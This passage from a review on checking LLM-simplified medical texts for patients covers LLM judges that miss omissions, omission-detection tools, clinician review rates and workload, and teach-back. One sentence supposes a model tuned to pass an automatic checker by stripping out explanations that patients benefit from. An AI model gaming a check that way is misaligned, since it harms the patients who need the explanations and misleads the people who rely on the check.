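On 200 questions, the system's answers had an average reading grade level of 7.2, compared with 10.9 for GPT-5 alone. But a GPT-4 judge rated GPT-5's answers as closer in meaning to the reference answers (3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.32). Giving the simplifier an offline glossary raised the system's closeness score to 3.72 and its grade level to 8.3. Removing the accuracy reviewer made no significant difference to any measure.

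This is because the reviewer stepped in only when the answer was too dissimilar to the patient's question, and it didn't compare the answer with the discharge summary. If a patient asks "What dose should I take?", an answer with the wrong dose is as similar to the question as one with the right dose.

A checker that does read the source can still miss omissions. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested LLM checkers on 500 pairs of clinical notes, with a single error planted in one note of each pair. They measured how reliably the checkers scored the flawed note below the other, with 0.5 equal to chance. Eight versions of the checker reached 0.79 to 0.94 when the error was an addition or alteration, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when it was an omission. Rewording the prompt or taking a vote among several checks didn't fix this.

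This is probably because "Is anything missing?" gives the model no text to examine. Checking worked better when a model first listed the facts in the source and then looked for each one in the note. One version caught 25% of the notes with omissions and raised false alarms on 2.7% of sound notes. Another caught 37%, with false alarms on 6.2%. These were the best checkers, but they still missed well over half of the omissions, and both did badly when the missing fact was restated elsewhere in the note.

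In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) addressed a different part of the problem, deciding which facts matter. They trained a model on 5,000 hospital admissions to predict which sentences in a patient's notes the doctor had included in the summary. For a new summary, the model picks the 100 most important sentences in the record, and an LLM checks whether the summary covers each one. The check takes under 20 seconds and costs 3 to 13 cents. Two clinicians reviewed the ten top-ranked omissions for each of 25 summaries by Gemini 2.5 Pro. On average, at least one of them confirmed 5.6 omissions per summary, compared with 3.3 for a checker that asked an LLM to judge importance.

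These tools check documents written for clinicians, and using them on patient texts raises two further problems. The model behind *OmitEHR* learned what doctors tell other doctors, which may not include instructions patients need, such as when to weigh themselves. Automatic checkers can also mistake good explanations for errors. In *Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries*, on cancer research, a checker flagged unsupported content in 40.6% of lay summaries by human experts but only 9.6% of LLMs' scientific summaries. The two sets came from different collections, but the researchers think the main reason was the background that people add to help lay readers. A hospital that tuned its model to pass such a check could remove explanations that patients benefit from.

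### What clinicians catch, and how long it takes

Clinicians can tell a helpful explanation from a misleading one. In *Large language model–based simplification of breast imaging reports*, a multicentre study from November 2026, radiologists and general practitioners reviewed the simplified reports before patients saw them and judged 10.5% potentially misleading. Clinicians also notice problems of emphasis, which automatic checkers rarely look for. The four neuroradiologists in *Evaluating the Quality and Understandability of Radiology Report Summaries Generated by ChatGPT* found information missing in 5% of their reviews, but too much emphasis on a finding in 12% and too little in 18%.

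Human checking can remove most errors. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes from speech, cites a drop in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% after people checked the drafts.

In a less reassuring 2025 experiment, 20 primary care physicians worked through 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained planted errors (PCMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*). According to Epocrates, they sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts without edits, and 13 to 15 of the 20 didn't deal with the errors adequately. Yet 75% of the physicians considered the drafts safe. Nobody has published the same test with simplified reports, which are usually longer than message replies and which a reviewer has to compare with a second document.

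Experts disagree about whether omissions are especially hard for people to catch. *For the record* says they may be, because the reviewer has to notice that something is missing. Fox and colleagues cite another planted-error study in which physicians caught omissions about as often as other errors. If that result holds, people and automatic checkers have different weaknesses, which is a good reason to use both.

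Time is the harder constraint. *For the record* reports an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a draft consultation note. At that rate, a hospital that sends out 100,000 simplified reports a year would need 7,500 hours of clinicians' time, or four to five people working full-time. Even one minute per report would take nearly 1,700 hours. Checking a short scan report may well take less time than editing a consultation note, but the Munich and Emory teams didn't have to check reports at this scale.

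Experience with drafted replies suggests that a model's draft doesn't reliably save more time than checking it takes. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians had to edit nearly all the drafts and that measured time savings were inconsistent. In C4TBH's *AI drafted patient portal messages increase physician editing time*, researchers at Dartmouth report that editing a draft can take longer than writing the reply. The comparison is less relevant to simplified reports. Few clinicians would otherwise write one, so reviewing the model's version is new work.

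Review also delays the simplified text. Naidu and colleagues report that patients in the randomised trial by Berigan and colleagues waited a median of about three to four days for their simplified reports. Patients who already have the original and want an explanation that evening will probably ask a chatbot.

Automatic checkers are fast enough to help. At the prices in *OmitEHR*, screening 100,000 texts would cost between $3,000 and $13,000. With detection rates like those Fox and colleagues found, clinicians who read only the flagged texts would miss most omissions. It would be safer to give reviewers the list of possible omissions along with every high-risk text, such as those about medicine changes and cancer staging, and a random sample of the others. Naidu and colleagues are stricter and recommend that a clinician approve every text before release, with additional periodic sampling.

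### Asking patients to say it back

With teach-back, a clinician explains something, asks the patient to repeat it in their own words, corrects any mistake and asks again. For the invented furosemide letter, a nurse might ask, "What will you do if you've gained 2.5 kg by Wednesday?" A patient whose simplified letter left out the higher dose can't answer, so teach-back, unlike the other methods here, can expose gaps in both the text and the patient's understanding. This check works only if the nurse knows the original instruction and thinks to ask about it.

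In *Enhancing Patient Understanding of Hospitalization and Post-Discharge Needs*, a hospital team combined a one-page summary, a spoken explanation by a physician and teach-back. These covered the diagnosis, hospital treatment, medication changes and follow-up, much like the quiz in the Duke experiment. Patients understood more whatever their education, and improved most on medication changes. The team hasn't yet compared the method with standard discharge practice in a controlled study, and the effects of its three parts can't be separated. The team also plans to time the method, because it isn't sure that a busy ward could manage it.

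Software might take over some of the conversation. *AI-Augmented Teach-Back in Dentistry* describes how speech recognition could transcribe a patient's answer so that an AI system could check its meaning. It cites word error rates of 10% to 15% and argues that this is accurate enough for judging understanding, though not for an exact transcript. That is probably true for an answer like "I rinse with salt water", but relying on the transcript is riskier when the answer depends on a number or the word "not".

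Researchers have tested AI discharge teachers mainly on simulated patients. In *DischargeBench* (2026), an LLM plays a patient, talks to the AI teacher and then answers six questions, and a judge grades the answers against the discharge note. *DischargeSim* (2025) acknowledges that scripted profiles may not reflect how unpredictable real patients are. Since LLMs have overestimated how easily people find information in discharge summaries, a simulated patient may pass a teach-back that a tired person going home would fail.
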